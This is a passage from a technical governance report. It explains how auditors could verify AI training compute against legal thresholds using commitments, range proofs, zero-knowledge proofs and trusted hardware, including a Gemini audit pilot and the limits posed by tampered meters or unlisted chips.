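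MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes the closest recent trial, a pilot that tested a model instead of adding up usage. The auditing organisation AVERI tested Google's Gemini with prompts that Google couldn't see, while Google kept the model's weights from AVERI. Hardware attestation helped protect both. The pilot shows that a major developer will take part in such a test, but the auditors still had to trust Google for parts of it.

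### A valid proof of a false total

Suppose someone has altered chip B's meter so that it records 2 units instead of 4. The chip's commitment becomes 14 instead of 9, and the product of the three commitments becomes 7. The operator announces a total of 13, the auditor calculates 2^13 × 3^6 and gets 7, and the proof is valid. The cryptography guarantees that the total follows from the readings, but chip B's reading is wrong. Microsoft (2016) acknowledges that private electricity billing also depends on correct readings and relies on tamper-evident hardware to ensure them.

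An unlisted chip causes a similar problem. If a fourth chip did 10 units of work but never issued a commitment, the product would omit that work. A range proof would show that the three listed chips did less than 20 units combined, even though the real total was 25. As with any log, the auditor needs an inventory of chips from another source.

Hiding the readings can make false ones harder to find, because the auditor can no longer compare each chip's figure with its electricity use. Opening a small random sample of the readings partly solves this problem. The operator has already committed to every reading, so it can't adjust the figures after learning which chips the auditor picked. Inspectors could then test those chips' meters and leave the rest of the records sealed.

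For a law that sets a threshold in FLOP, a hidden sum with occasional openings seems to be the best choice, since the more expensive proofs mainly establish which model the chips ran. The methods compare as follows:

| Method | What it guarantees | What the auditor has to trust | Cost | Maturity in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commitments and a range proof | The signed readings add up to less than the threshold | The meters and the list of chips | Seconds of ordinary computing | Implemented for electricity billing; AI chips lack the signed meters it needs |
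| Masks that cancel | The total of the submitted figures is correct | The meters, the list, and participants who don't pool their secrets | Low, with extra messages after failures | Private aggregation has run on a production electricity meter |
| Zero-knowledge proof of inference | A committed model produces a given reply | The cryptography and the checking software | About 70–95 times the GPU time of reading a prompt | Research prototypes |
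| Zero-knowledge proof of training | Sampled steps match a declared run whose calculated FLOP are below a cap | The network devices and the cryptography | An estimated 2–10% of training cost, plus the proofs | A proposal |
| Trusted hardware | An approved program compared the total with the threshold | The meters, the list, and the processor's maker and defences | Very low for a sum | Processors are available; the pilot tested a model, not a compute total |
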